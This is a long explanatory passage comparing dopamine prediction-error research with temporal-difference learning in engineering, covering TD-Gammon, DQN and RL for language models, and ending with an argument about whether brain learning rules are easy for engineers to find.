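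In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the inner part of the dorsal striatum while exposing 14 rats to two pairs of neutral cues, A followed by B and C followed by D. At first every cue produced a burst of dopamine. All the bursts shrank with repetition, as a response to novelty would, but those at B and D, the cues the rats could now predict, shrank faster and further.

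Two smaller groups of rats helped rule out other explanations. In five rats, the researchers reversed each pair, so that B came before A and D before C. The dopamine response to B and D returned at once, although the rats had met these cues many times. In six others, they swapped the second cues, so that D followed A and B followed C. The second cue was still familiar and arrived at its usual time, but dopamine rose again, more slowly than before. The rats had apparently learned which cue to expect, not only that some cue would come.

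In the final test, control rats spent more time at the food port during A than during C, so they had worked out that A meant food. But their dopamine responses to the two cues were similar. If dopamine carried only value, and the rats had inferred A's value, the response should have been larger for A. Costa and colleagues suggest that their measurement may have missed a small difference, or that the response reflected something the two cues had in common.

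Sensory errors also occur when the event is a reward. In the preprint *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors*, Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recorded from neurons in the VTA of rats and changed either the number or the flavour of the drops the animals expected. The neurons briefly fired more at extra drops, which a reward prediction error explains, and they also fired more when the flavour changed. According to Costa and colleagues, earlier recordings had shown that single neurons can respond to both kinds of change.

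*The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information* (2025), a review by Thorsten Kahnt and Geoffrey Schoenbaum, contrasts the error in TD models, which concerns only value, with the other things dopamine may teach. Schoenbaum co-wrote the studies by Sharpe, Takahashi and Costa, so it would be useful for other laboratories to repeat them. The evidence is already hard to dismiss because it includes both recordings and interventions. But if dopamine responds to a change of flavour, a synapse that receives only a burst has no information about whether the reward was larger than expected or merely different.

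### Does dopamine simply drive movement?

Many dopamine neurons, especially those at the outer edge of the substantia nigra, become active around the time an animal moves. The usual interpretation, according to *Action prediction error*, the preprint of the mouse study with the sounds, is that dopamine helps start movements and make them vigorous. In support, several laboratories found that stimulating dopamine neurons could start a movement or speed one up. If driving movement were dopamine's main function, its resemblance to a teaching signal might be incidental.

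But when researchers matched the stimulation to the size of natural dopamine responses, it no longer started or invigorated movements, though the animals still learned from it. Greenstreet and colleagues stimulated the tail of the striatum in mice that had been standing still for a second, and the mice were no more likely to move. In the primate equivalent of this region, dopamine neurons become active before eye movements to the opposite side and do not distinguish between reward outcomes.

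Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that all movement-related dopamine activity in the striatum may be action prediction error. They cite a lever-pressing task in which this activity declined with practice, and bursts in the outer dorsal striatum whose size depends on how predictable the next movement is. The proposal goes well beyond their own data, which come from one part of the striatum. It also doesn't obviously explain the force-tuned neurons that Bakhurin and colleagues found.

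*Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* (2019) notes that the response to reward prediction errors is shorter and sharper than the changes in dopamine activity around movement, and varies much less from cell to cell. It adds that nobody had yet explained how prediction-error coding could produce such varied movement responses. The two kinds of activity may therefore have different functions, even where dopamine carries both.

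### Does dopamine set the speed of learning?

A teaching signal could carry the size and direction of an animal's prediction error, which is δ in the TD rule, or it could set how much of that error the animal corrects, which is the learning rate α. A large burst of dopamine could speed up learning in either case.

Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, argue that dopamine normally sets the rate. Their theory also changes what the animal learns: it adjusts its policy directly, without learning values first. A learner of this kind varies its behaviour at random, compares how well each attempt went with how well it expected to do, and makes the better variations more likely. Engineers call this a policy-gradient method:

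change in policy = learning rate × performance error × direction of the latest variation

Thirsty mice heard a half-second tone and, a second later, received sweetened water whatever they did. Over hundreds of trials they learned to collect it faster, partly by licking before it arrived. The performance error was the difference between a mouse's expected and actual speed in collecting the water. A model that learned a policy from this error fitted the behaviour of nine mice better than a model that learned values, when both had the same number of adjustable parameters.

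To tell whether dopamine changes the learning rate or the error, the researchers needed trials on which the two changes would push learning in opposite directions. A mouse that licks early is already prepared, so chance mostly makes it slower than expected, and its performance error tends to be negative. A mouse that has not licked expects to be slow, so chance mostly makes it faster, and its error tends to be positive. The table uses errors of −0.2 and 0.2 and a normal learning rate of 0.1, and assumes that extra dopamine either doubles the rate or adds 0.5 to the error.

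| Trial | Change in early licking, no extra dopamine | If extra dopamine doubles the rate | If extra dopamine adds to the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse licked before the water | −0.02 | −0.04 | +0.03 |
| Mouse did not lick before the water | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.07 |

Extra dopamine should encourage early licking in both cases if dopamine signals a prediction error, but if it sets the learning rate, giving it after early licking should, oddly, discourage it.

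Coddington and colleagues used light to roughly double the dopamine response to the water. Five mice received the extra dopamine only on trials when they had licked early, and six only on trials when they had not. By the end of training, the first group licked less before the water than the second (p = 0.002) and had a smaller dopamine response to the tone. The rate theory predicts both effects. In their simulations, none of four alternatives, including two versions of TD learning, produced both.

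When Coddington and colleagues made the stimulation longer and stronger, so that dopamine rose several times as high as for natural reward, the result reversed. Four mice given this stimulation after early licking began to lick more. In a separate experiment, ten mice saw a flash of light followed by a burst of dopamine about as large as the response to water. After five sessions, the flash produced no dopamine response in these mice, but it did in seven mice whose bursts were about five times as large. Coddington and colleagues conclude that very large bursts act partly as prediction errors, whereas natural ones only set the rate of learning.

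This seriously challenges the stimulation experiments behind the TD account. Steinberg's rats, for example, got one second of light pulses at each reward, compared with 150 milliseconds in the calibrated experiments. If unnaturally strong bursts teach differently, learning from them doesn't show what natural dopamine does.

Several results still favour the view that dopamine signals an error rather than a learning rate. Chang and colleagues found that a brief pause in dopamine firing could teach rats to expect less, even though they still got their reward. If dopamine set the learning rate, a pause should slow learning but wouldn't be expected to reverse what the animal has learned. The silencing experiments of Maes and colleagues also don't depend on the strength of stimulation. Campbell and colleagues matched their stimulation to a drop of water and saw the usual signs of a TD error develop,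 though they were small.

The rate theory also needs an error signal from somewhere other than dopamine. Coddington and colleagues included one in their model, but their experiments measured dopamine and did not find cells that signal how well the mouse performed. The theory can explain why dopamine would look like a reward prediction error in recordings. In the model, the learning rate depends on the mouse's actions and its reactions to the water. Both change as the mouse learns to prepare for the water, so an expected reward eventually produces a smaller signal than an unexpected one.

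Their experiments may also help show whether dopamine prompts behaviour directly. Adding dopamine at the tone did not change how much trained mice licked on that trial, which is evidence against the direct effect that Hennig and colleagues inferred.

### Can TD learning be stretched to fit?

Some of these findings need only a change in what the TD rule predicts. The successor representation replaces the prediction of reward with predictions of events. For cue B, the learner keeps a number M for each state, meaning how much of B it expects from there on. With x(t) equal to 1 when B arrives and 0 otherwise, the error is

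δ(t) = x(t) + γM(t+1) − M(t)

This is the TD error with an event in place of the reward. Suppose A leads to B, γ is 1 and the learning rate is 0.5. The error when B arrives is 1 on the first trial, 0.5 on the second and 0.25 on the third. If B then comes first, the error returns to 1. The bursts at the predicted cues in Costa's rats followed much the same pattern. If B is later worth 1 because it brings food, the learner multiplies that value by M for A and gets a value of nearly 1 for A. The learner therefore shows sensory preconditioning even though A was never paired directly with food.

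The successor representation explains dopamine less well when a cue is followed by a different cue than expected. If D follows A in place of the expected B, the error for D is 1 and the error for B is −1. These add up to 0, yet dopamine rose. The same problem arises when one flavour replaces another. A brain could avoid this cancellation by sending the errors through separate neurons. Dopamine neurons can't fire much less than usual, so a measurement that pools them could then show a net rise. But the separate signals would still have to reach separate synapses, which may be difficult because a single dopamine neuron's fibre spreads over a wide area.

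A different extension still predicts reward but divides the error among neurons. It grew out of Ben Engelhard's recordings of dopamine neurons in the VTA while mice performed a complex decision task. According to The Transmitter, Nathaniel Daw advised Engelhard to fit the confusing results to the standard reward prediction error model. In the feature-specific model that followed, value is the sum of contributions from features of the situation, such as a landmark or the animal's position. Each dopamine neuron signals the change in one contribution, plus a share of any reward.

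Suppose two features, position and a landmark, contribute to predicted value, and there is no discounting. Position already contributes 0.2 when the landmark appears and adds 0.4. A reward of 1 then arrives and ends the trial.

| Event | Neuron for the landmark | Neuron for position | Sum, equal to the ordinary TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark appears | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Reward arrives | 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.4 |

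Only one of the two neurons responds to the landmark, but both respond at the reward. This roughly matches the recordings, in which responses varied during the task and were more uniform at its end. The same idea can also explain neurons that respond to particular movements, if actions are among the features.

*Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* reports dopamine signals in the inner dorsal striatum that were specific to visual features. This fits the model if this part of the striatum mainly influences the dopamine neurons that supply it. The study notes that the visual responses could instead come from the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that receives signals from the eyes.

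The feature-specific model can't explain dopamine responses to neutral cues. If no feature has value, every contribution and every error is 0, but in Costa's rats the dopamine responses depended on which neutral cue the rats expected. The model in this form also gives every neuron a share of the reward, which doesn't fit the tail of the striatum. So neither extension explains all the findings, and an account that combined them with action prediction errors would need at least three kinds of dopamine signal.

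### Which of these rules did engineers already have?

Engineers had a close relative of every one of these rules, but neuroscientists didn't always get the idea from them.

| What dopamine would teach | Closest engineering method | Where the neuroscientists' idea came from |
|---|---|---|
| To repeat an action | Imitation learning | Theories of habit |
| Which event follows which | Learned world models, successor representation | Conditioning experiments, later explained with machine learning |
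| How fast to change a policy | Policy gradients with an adaptive learning rate | Machine learning |
| Value, one feature at a time | TD learning with value summed over features | TD learning |

The action prediction error has the same form as the rule used in imitation learning, where a program is shown what a demonstrator does in each situation and moves its own prediction towards that action. Around 1990 Dean Pomerleau used this approach to train a network to steer a van from a human driver's example. In the mouse, the demonstrator would be the animal's own reward system, and the habit system would copy it. Greenstreet and colleagues trace their signal to models of habit, not to imitation learning, so it looks like researchers reached a similar rule by different routes. The coincidence isn't especially surprising, because the formula is simple: it is the Widrow-Hoff rule of 1960 with an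 action as the target. Theorists did make a link with engineering in 2022, when they showed that an action prediction error would let the brain learn about one policy while following another, which engineers call off-policy learning.

In research on learned world models, psychology and engineering borrowed from each other. Psychologists had studied sensory preconditioning since the 1930s. In 1990, Sutton published Dyna, a program that learns a model of its surroundings and practises in it. The experiments on dopamine and neutral cues use the psychologists' method and the engineers' distinction between model-based and model-free learning. Peter Dayan published the successor representation in 1993 as a way to improve TD learning, and other researchers later proposed that dopamine carries the error used to learn this representation. They were explaining results that had already surprised people,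 so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

Coddington and colleagues borrowed most directly from machine learning. The name of their model, ACTR, stands for "adaptive rate, cost of performance to REINFORCE", after a policy-gradient method that Ronald Williams published in 1992. They took the adaptive rate from methods for training artificial networks. They also compare the brain's possible mixture of policy learning and value learning with AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go using separate policy and value networks. But the idea that surprise should change the speed of learning is older than those training methods, and was part of Pearce and Hall's 1980 theory of conditioning.

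## What did engineers still need once they had the rule?

The temporal-difference (TD) rule corrects predictions, but engineers still needed ways to turn what a machine senses into states, decide what should count as a reward, learn about untried actions, and train networks with many layers. Sutton's paper on the rule appeared in 1988, but no program used a version of it to learn video games from the images on the screen until 2013. It is also unclear how much TD learning has contributed to today's strongest AI systems, because one prominent method for training language models to reason has no learned value function.

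### What the rule leaves open

In a simple example, the learner stores a separate value for each state and visits each one many times. Backgammon has more than 10²⁰ possible positions, so a program would rarely see the same one twice and would have little chance to learn a separate value for each. Engineers handle this with function approximation, in which a formula with adjustable weights calculates the value from features of the state. Adjusting the weights for one position also changes the values of similar positions.

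The simplest formula is a weighted sum, as in Samuel's checkers program. But according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning and Its Neuroscientific Implications* (Botvinick, Wang and colleagues, 2020), researchers have long known that intelligent behaviour needs something more flexible. In backgammon, for example, holding a certain point helps a player early in the game but becomes a burden near the end. A weighted sum of the pieces' positions gives that point the same value throughout. A neural network with a layer of "hidden" units between its input and output can do better, because those units can respond to combinations of features.

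The TD error alone doesn't determine how to change each weight in a network, because the error is one number and the network may have thousands of weights. Backpropagation, a method from outside reinforcement learning, calculates how much a small change in each weight would alter the network's prediction. The program then changes each weight in proportion to the TD error multiplied by that effect.

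A learner also needs a way to explore. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 1 and another gives 2, and the learner values both at 0. If it tries the first lever and then always picks the one it values most, it will never try the second. Jensen simulated an agent that always took the action it valued most. It learned good values along its usual path but not for distant places that it rarely or never visited.

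The designer also has to decide what the reward is. Games make this easy, because the rules define a win.

### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, tried the rule on backgammon. In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (1992), he examined whether TD methods could train networks on complex problems. He described the resulting program, TD-Gammon, more fully in 1995.

TD-Gammon learned by playing against itself. At each turn its network predicted the outcome of every legal move, and the program chose the move with the best prediction for the side to play. It then adjusted its earlier predictions towards the newest one, using eligibility traces to update predictions from further back. It used the actual result only at the end of the game. Tesauro (1995) admitted in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that this looked unlikely to work. The network began with random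 weights, so it played its first games at random, and they often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in a normal game.

Even so, TD-Gammon picked up basic tactics in the first few thousand games. After 200,000 games, a network with 40 hidden units that received only the positions of the pieces played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. Tesauro then added the features he had designed by hand for Neurogammon, such as the strength of a blockade. The new version beat every previous backgammon program. So the TD rule and self-play made a decent player, but the best version also used human knowledge about how to describe a position.

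The first version of TD-Gammon lost 13 points in 51 games against top players in 1991. The second lost seven points in 38 games the following year, and a later one lost one point in 40 games against the former world champion Bill Robertie. A few dozen games are a small sample in a game with dice, but experts also studied the program's moves and changed their own play. For 30 years, nearly all of them had played certain opening rolls with a risky move called slotting. After TD-Gammon rated a different move higher, slotting almost disappeared from tournaments.

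### Why it was hard to repeat

Other researchers tried the same method on chess, Go and checkers with less success. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, from 1996, reports that in other games the method had not come close to matching TD-Gammon. Many researchers came to believe that the method worked only in backgammon.

Tesauro had already suggested why backgammon might be unusually easy. The dice make a program explore positions it would not have chosen. In a game without chance, a program that plays itself may repeat a narrow set of games and learn a bad strategy that works against itself. Backgammon games also end even when both sides play at random, so the program always gets a result to learn from. A small change in a position usually changes the chance of winning only slightly, so a network can learn these values more easily than the win, loss or draw of a chess position.

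Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, tested how much of the success came from the game itself. They used a similar network without TD learning or backpropagation. Their program made small random changes to the current champion's weights to create a challenger, then played the two against each other. If the challenger won clearly, the program moved the champion's weights 5 per cent of the way towards the challenger's. After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40 per cent of its games against PUBEVAL, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on human preferences.

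Pollack and Blair concluded that TD learning had given Tesauro some advantage but was not essential. Their evidence for the advantage is at least as strong as their evidence that TD learning was not essential. Their network loses to a moderately good program, so it is far from the level of a world champion. But the experiment shows that a weak method can learn a good deal from self-play at backgammon, so TD-Gammon's success was weaker evidence for the TD rule than it seemed.

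### When predictions run away

When each state has its own value, TD learning settles on the right values, given enough experience. With function approximation it may not, because correcting one state's value also changes others, including the value the learner is using as its target.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two states that share a single weight, w. The estimated value of the first state is w, and that of the second is 2w. The first state always leads to the second, and there are no rewards, so the correct w is 0. Suppose w starts at 1, γ is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.1, and the learner updates only the first state. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, so w rises to 1.08. This also raises the second state's estimated value to 2.16, so the next error is larger.

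| Updates so far | Value of first state | Value of second state | Next error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 2.16 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 2.16 | 4.32 | 1.73 |
| 50 | 46.9 | 93.8 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 2,200 | 4,400 | 1,760 |

The learner's target moves away twice as fast as the learner approaches it. Updating the second state often enough would stop this. While the learner stays in that state, the error is 0.9 × 2w − 2w = −0.2w. Because the state's value is twice the weight, each update lowers w by 0.1 × 2 × 0.2w = 0.04w, whereas each update of the first state raises it by 0.08w. If the learner spends at least three steps in the second state for every step in the first, and updates each state as often as it visits it, w falls towards 0.

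The values diverge only if the learner's data come in the wrong proportions. This can easily happen in off-policy learning, because the data come from a different policy than the one being learned about. Sutton and Barto call the combination of function approximation, off-policy learning and updating predictions from other predictions the "deadly triad". TD-Gammon avoided it because it learned about the same policy it was playing.

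Researchers had found such examples by the mid-1990s, and most went back to weighted sums, which had better guarantees but required someone to design good features for each new problem.

### Learning from the screen

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) at DeepMind returned to neural networks in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, training a program called the deep Q-network (DQN) on seven Atari 2600 games. The network received the last four frames of the screen, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and learned by Q-learning, with a separate output for each possible action. Nobody designed features for it, and the group used the same network design and settings for all seven games. DQN scored higher than every earlier program on six of them and beat a human expert on three.

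The designers filled the other gaps with simple choices. The reward was the change in the game's score, which they set to 1 for any gain and −1 for any loss so that the same learning rate would suit every game. As a result, the program couldn't distinguish a large gain from a small one. To make it explore, they had it choose every action at random at first, then gradually reduced the share of random actions to one in ten over the first million frames.

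Their most important addition was experience replay, which Long-Ji Lin had proposed in the early 1990s. The program stored its last million steps, each with the screen, the action, the reward and the next screen, and learned from small random samples of them. Without replay, a network learns from a run of almost identical frames. Its choices also affect what it sees next. If it starts moving left more often, most of its new data will come from the left-hand side, and it may get stuck there. Replay breaks up these runs by mixing old and new experience. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, a post by the developers, reports that performance deteriorated severely when they switched replay off.

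The steps stored for replay come from older versions of the policy, so the program has to learn off-policy, which completes the deadly triad. The 2015 version of DQN partly remedied this by calculating the targets with a second copy of the network, which was updated only occasionally. In the two-state example, this would hold the target still for a while after each correction, but it would only slow the divergence, because the copy is eventually updated too.

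Van Hasselt and colleagues later investigated why DQN works at all. They trained 336 variants on 57 Atari games, three times each. With rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, no true value can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so any larger prediction must be wrong. With plain Q-learning, predictions exceeded 100 in 61 per cent of runs. Q-learning bases its target on the highest of its predictions for the next state, so it tends to pick one that is too high by chance. Variants with a separate target network were the most stable. Predictions often rose above a million, then came back down, and none grew without limit.

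These results are reassuring, but they aren't an explanation. The researchers had expected larger networks to be more stable, because a large network can keep its states further apart, and found that they were less stable. With the 2015 agent, 27 years after Sutton's paper, engineers had a method that usually worked, but they still couldn't predict when it would fail.

### Minutes and hours

DQN and its successors also needed far more practice than people do. In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) recruited people online to play one of four games they had never played, for at least 15 minutes. The researchers compared these players with an improved version of DQN that had practised for 46, 115 or 920 hours. They had chosen two games in which people beat the program's final score and two in which people did not.

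People played better than chance within a minute. In all four games, they passed the scores the program reached after 115 hours within a few minutes of play. Tsividis and colleagues point out that the comparison is unfair in one respect, because people start with a working visual system and the program had to learn to see as well as to play.

To find out what else people bring, the researchers changed one of the games, Frostbite, in which a player jumps between ice floes and builds an igloo. They blurred some of the objects so that players could not recognise birds or fish. Players' first scores averaged 417, not significantly different from 356 in the normal game, so knowing what the objects are apparently matters little. Players who read the manual first averaged 1,848, and those who watched someone else play for about a minute and a half averaged 1,144. Tsividis and colleagues think that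 people start with general expectations about objects, quickly form a theory of how the game works, and use it to plan. Plain Q-learning has no such theory, since it stores only how good each action has been.

The gap in practice time has since narrowed. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a later agent called Bigger, Better, Faster that reached a superhuman average on 26 Atari games after two hours of play, as long as the professional tester practised each game for the original DQN comparison. So the early agents needed so much practice partly because of the methods they used.

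### Do language models use TD errors?

After DQN, researchers applied deep reinforcement learning to StarCraft II and to a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube, and they combined it with planning to play chess and Go. TD learning plays a smaller part in language models, which now attract the most attention.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. This doesn't need a reward, because the text contains the right answer. They then use reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. This second stage adjusts the policy directly, as policy-gradient methods do, and may include a critic.

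Proximal policy optimisation, a 2017 method that developers used for early chatbots, usually has a critic, a second network that predicts the final score from an unfinished answer. The changes in its prediction along the way are TD errors. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its 2025 reasoning model, R1, with group relative policy optimisation, which has no critic. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer's error is its score minus the group's average. If two of eight answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so the error is 0.75 for a right answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. The method then rescales these errors.

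This is a reward prediction error but not a TD error, because it doesn't include a later prediction. In that respect DeepSeek's method is closer to the Rescorla-Wagner rule. It doesn't need a critic because a computer can try the same question repeatedly and measure the average reward directly. An animal can't repeat the same situation exactly, so it has to predict the reward.

R1 learned from a vast amount of human text before its reinforcement learning, so VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* overstates the case when it cites R1 as proof that reinforcement learning with a simple reward signal is enough to learn complex reasoning. R1's training method is published, but the developers of the strongest models reveal little about theirs, so outsiders can't tell how many still use a critic.

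### The case for learning from experience

In a 2025 essay on what they call the "era of experience", Sutton and David Silver, one of DQN's developers, argue that progress from human data alone is slowing and that agents should learn continually from what happens when they act. They expect data from this experience eventually to dwarf the human data that AI systems use. They suggest this shift may already have begun, citing AlphaProof, the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

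The claim about slowing progress is difficult to test, because developers of leading models had already added reinforcement learning by the time the essay appeared. The systems cited as evidence for learning from experience also relied on human data. AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs, and R1 from human text. A sceptic could reasonably say that these systems worked because people had already supplied the knowledge, which reinforcement learning then refined. The experiments with Frostbite support this view, since people who read a manual or watched another player did much better than people who had only their own experience.

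Sutton has not softened his view. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. On the Sequoia Capital podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they call training on synthetic data "a big mistake."

If Silver and Sutton are right, TD learning may become more important again. An agent that acts for months in a changing world can't wait for a final score or return to its starting point, and the rule was designed for that situation. But they argue for learning from experience in general, and DeepSeek's method already does a version of that without TD errors.

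### What an animal starts with

A mouse in a dopamine experiment can already see, smell and walk, so it doesn't start from random weights. It also finds some things rewarding without anyone having to design the reward. Jeong and colleagues' mice, for example, licked eagerly at their first drop of sugar water, so their brains treated sugar as good before any prediction error could have taught them to. How the brain determines what is rewarding is a separate question from how it learns to predict rewards, and Nathaniel Daw considers the first question unsolved.

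The learning rule doesn't supply the mouse's states either. Botvinick and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning gave neuroscientists little guidance about how the brain represents a situation, just as it had given engineers little. Modellers of dopamine usually choose the states themselves, much as Tesauro chose features for backgammon. Networks like DQN are useful to neuroscientists partly because they learn to represent a situation and predict reward at the same time, so researchers can study how each affects the other.

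Training across many layers is harder to compare between brains and artificial networks. The synapses in the striatum that receive dopamine could learn from the error directly, but they are roughly a single layer of adjustable weights. The cortical layers that identify objects from visual input come earlier in the pathway, and a broadcast error doesn't indicate how much each of their synapses contributed to the prediction. Backpropagation calculates each weight's contribution in an artificial network, but the TD rule has no equivalent step.

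Animals may also face the deadly triad. Jensen notes that they can learn off-policy, by replaying earlier experience during sleep or by watching other animals. If they also learn from their own later predictions, and similar situations share synapses, their values could in principle diverge as w does in the example. Dopamine recordings alone can't show how a brain prevents this, because they measure the error, not how far a correction to one value spreads to others.

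## Does the match show that brain learning rules are easy for engineers to reach?

The match gives a little support to the idea that brain learning rules are easy for engineers to reach. It shows that engineers can arrive at something close to one of these rules before anyone has found it in the brain. It is weaker evidence about the brain's other rules, because the engineers drew on psychology, researchers went looking for the match, and nobody has counted the brain mechanisms that engineers have not reached. Someone who initially gave the idea a 50 per cent chance of being true might reasonably move to about 60 per cent.

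### The argument in full

Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Engineers found the temporal-difference (TD) rule without copying dopamine neurons.
2. The brain uses the TD rule or something very close to it.
3. If engineers found one of the brain's learning rules without copying it, that rule was easy for them to find.
4. The brain's other learning rules are about as easy to find.
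5. So engineers will find the brain's other learning rules just as readily.

The dates bear out the claim that engineers did not copy the neurons, although Sutton and Barto did borrow from psychology.

The claim that the brain uses the rule is also reasonably well supported. TD models are flexible enough to fit many results, so a good fit doesn't prove that the brain uses exactly this rule, but the argument only requires a rule close to the brain's.

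Twenty-nine years passed between Samuel's paper on checkers and Sutton's general account of the TD rule, so the rule was not easy in the sense of being found quickly. But work on games and work on conditioning both led towards it, and engineers and psychologists each arrived at the simpler error-correcting rule. These repeated discoveries are the best historical reason for calling the rule easy.

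The claim that the brain's other learning rules are about as easy to find has the least support. Engineers tend to find simple rules before complicated ones, so the rules they have found are probably easier than the ones they haven't. The TD error, for example, is one line of arithmetic. If the brain uses ten learning rules and engineers have found the three simplest, judging the other seven by those three would make them seem easier to find than they are.

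### A similar argument about evolution

A better-known argument uses evolution to judge how hard it is to build intelligence as a whole. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, call one version the argument from problem difficulty. Evolution produced human intelligence, so producing it must be "non-hard" for evolution. Evolution has no foresight, so the same task can't be extremely difficult for engineers, and they will probably do it before long.

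Shulman and Bostrom mostly examine the inference that because evolution produced human-level intelligence, producing it was not hard. Suppose such intelligence arises on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence arose on most planets with life. So we can't tell from the fact that we evolved whether intelligence arises rarely or often. They call this an observation selection effect.

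They also question the step from what evolution did to what engineers can do. The claim that engineers can do whatever evolution does without extraordinary luck requires evidence from outside the argument, and someone already confident enough in engineers wouldn't need the argument from evolution.

The TD rule could supply some of that outside evidence, because evolution and engineers came up with similar answers to the same problem. Shulman and Bostrom end by suggesting that computer scientists could study how easily ordinary programming reproduces what evolved designs do, and the history of TD learning is one small study of that kind. But the TD rule was chosen as an example because it had succeeded, so a better study would pick the evolved designs first and then see how many of them engineers could reproduce.

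Shulman and Bostrom's argument is also broader, because it covers any way of building an intelligent machine, whether or not the machine resembles a brain. Engineers could fail to find most of the brain's learning rules and still build intelligent machines by other methods, just as they built aeroplanes that don't flap their wings.

### Do engineers' successes escape the selection effect?

The selection effect applies to dopamine as well. If intelligence requires learning from prediction errors, every intelligent species will find such learning in its own brain, whether that learning evolves on most planets or arose on its planet by a fluke. But the selection effect doesn't guarantee that a species' engineers will discover the same rule. Ours could have spent the twentieth century on other methods and never come near it.

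An example from Shulman and Bostrom shows why the difference matters. They use the Self-Sampling Assumption, which says that observers should reason as if they were randomly chosen from all observers like them. Human intelligence does not depend on echolocation. Suppose we think it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1 per cent or on 100 per cent of planets with observers. After finding bats on Earth, we should think the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. But we were certain to find any trait that our intelligence requires, so finding one is no evidence about how common it is. A rediscovery by engineers is like echolocation in this respect, because we could have existed without it.

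So the reasoning holds, but only for how hard the rule was for engineers to find, not for how hard it was for evolution. Suppose human intelligence needed ten innovations, one of which occurs on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Engineers might reproduce the other nine while being nowhere near the tenth, and their record would look excellent until they tried it.

The selection effect also applies to what engineers can study. Engineers have brains and live among animals with similar ones. If intelligence requires learning from prediction errors, every species that produces engineers has living examples of such learning to study, however unlikely it was to evolve. Sutton and Barto's early models were attempts to explain examples of this kind. These examples give engineers hints about the rule, though they don't guarantee that engineers will find it. The match is therefore less surprising than it would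 be if engineers had worked in a world without animals.

Some philosophers would say that the evolutionary argument doesn't need evidence from engineering. They accept the Self-Indication Assumption, under which our existence is evidence that there are many observers like us. If intelligence evolves easily, there are vastly more such observers, so someone who was undecided beforehand should then consider easy evolution 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the extreme case of hard evolution. Shulman and Bostrom regard the choice between this assumption and the alternative as unsettled, and they acknowledge that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence.

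Their evidence about timing is more useful here. They consider a model in which evolution had to get through several very improbable steps before the Earth became uninhabitable. From the time evolution took and the time still left, they infer that at most one such step has occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Mice and monkeys both have the dopamine signal, so it is far older than that split. Engineers have therefore matched a brain mechanism that people share with mice, which is no evidence about how hard it would be to find whatever people have and mice lack.

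### Hard problems may have few good solutions

What Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, call the contravariance principle is a general reason to expect engineers and evolution to arrive at the same answers. The harder a task is, the fewer systems can do it, and the more alike those systems are likely to be. Many different networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a plain grey background, but far fewer can sort real photographs into 1,000 categories. A network that can is therefore more likely to resemble the visual system of a monkey, which also recognises objects well. Similarly, fins evolved in several lineages and are alike in the ways that matter for swimming.

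The best evidence for the principle comes from vision. Engineers trained networks to classify photographs without using any brain data, yet the networks' layers predicted the activity of neurons in successive visual areas of the monkey brain. Cao and Yamins add that the best of these models came from computer scientists who wanted to win image-recognition contests and knew hardly any neuroscience, although some of their methods descended from work that neuroscience had inspired decades earlier. TD learning has a similar history, with psychology in place of neuroscience.

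Predicting delayed reward may be a demanding task of this sort. An animal goes through each experience once, has limited memory, and can't wait until the end of its life to correct its predictions. If few rules work within those limits, engineers who accept the same limits should end up with the same rule.

Dopamine experiments mostly use very simple tasks, such as a light followed by juice. By Cao and Yamins's reasoning, a simple task has many solutions, so a model that reproduces the brain's behaviour on it may work quite differently inside. They therefore advise experimenters to start with a hard, realistic task. The dopamine results fit this reasoning, since the rival model ANCCR reproduced the classic recordings about as well as TD learning did.

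Even where the principle applies, it gives us reason to expect only that engineers who solve a hard problem will have found the brain's solution. They may still take a long time to solve it, because a problem with few solutions is usually harder than one with many. Cao and Yamins treat researchers' many failed attempts at object recognition as part of the evidence that it is difficult. If contravariance explains why the TD rule matches dopamine, the match is a sign that the problem was hard, so it is a poor reason to call the rule easy to find.

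For the match to show that brain learning rules are easy to reach, and not only similar to engineered ones, there must be a smooth path to them, along which partly correct versions are already useful. Shulman and Bostrom include such a path in their description of "non-hard" intelligence. The TD rule probably had one. The simpler Rescorla-Wagner rule already explains blocking, and adding the next prediction turns it into the TD rule. The brain's other learning rules may not have such useful intermediate versions.

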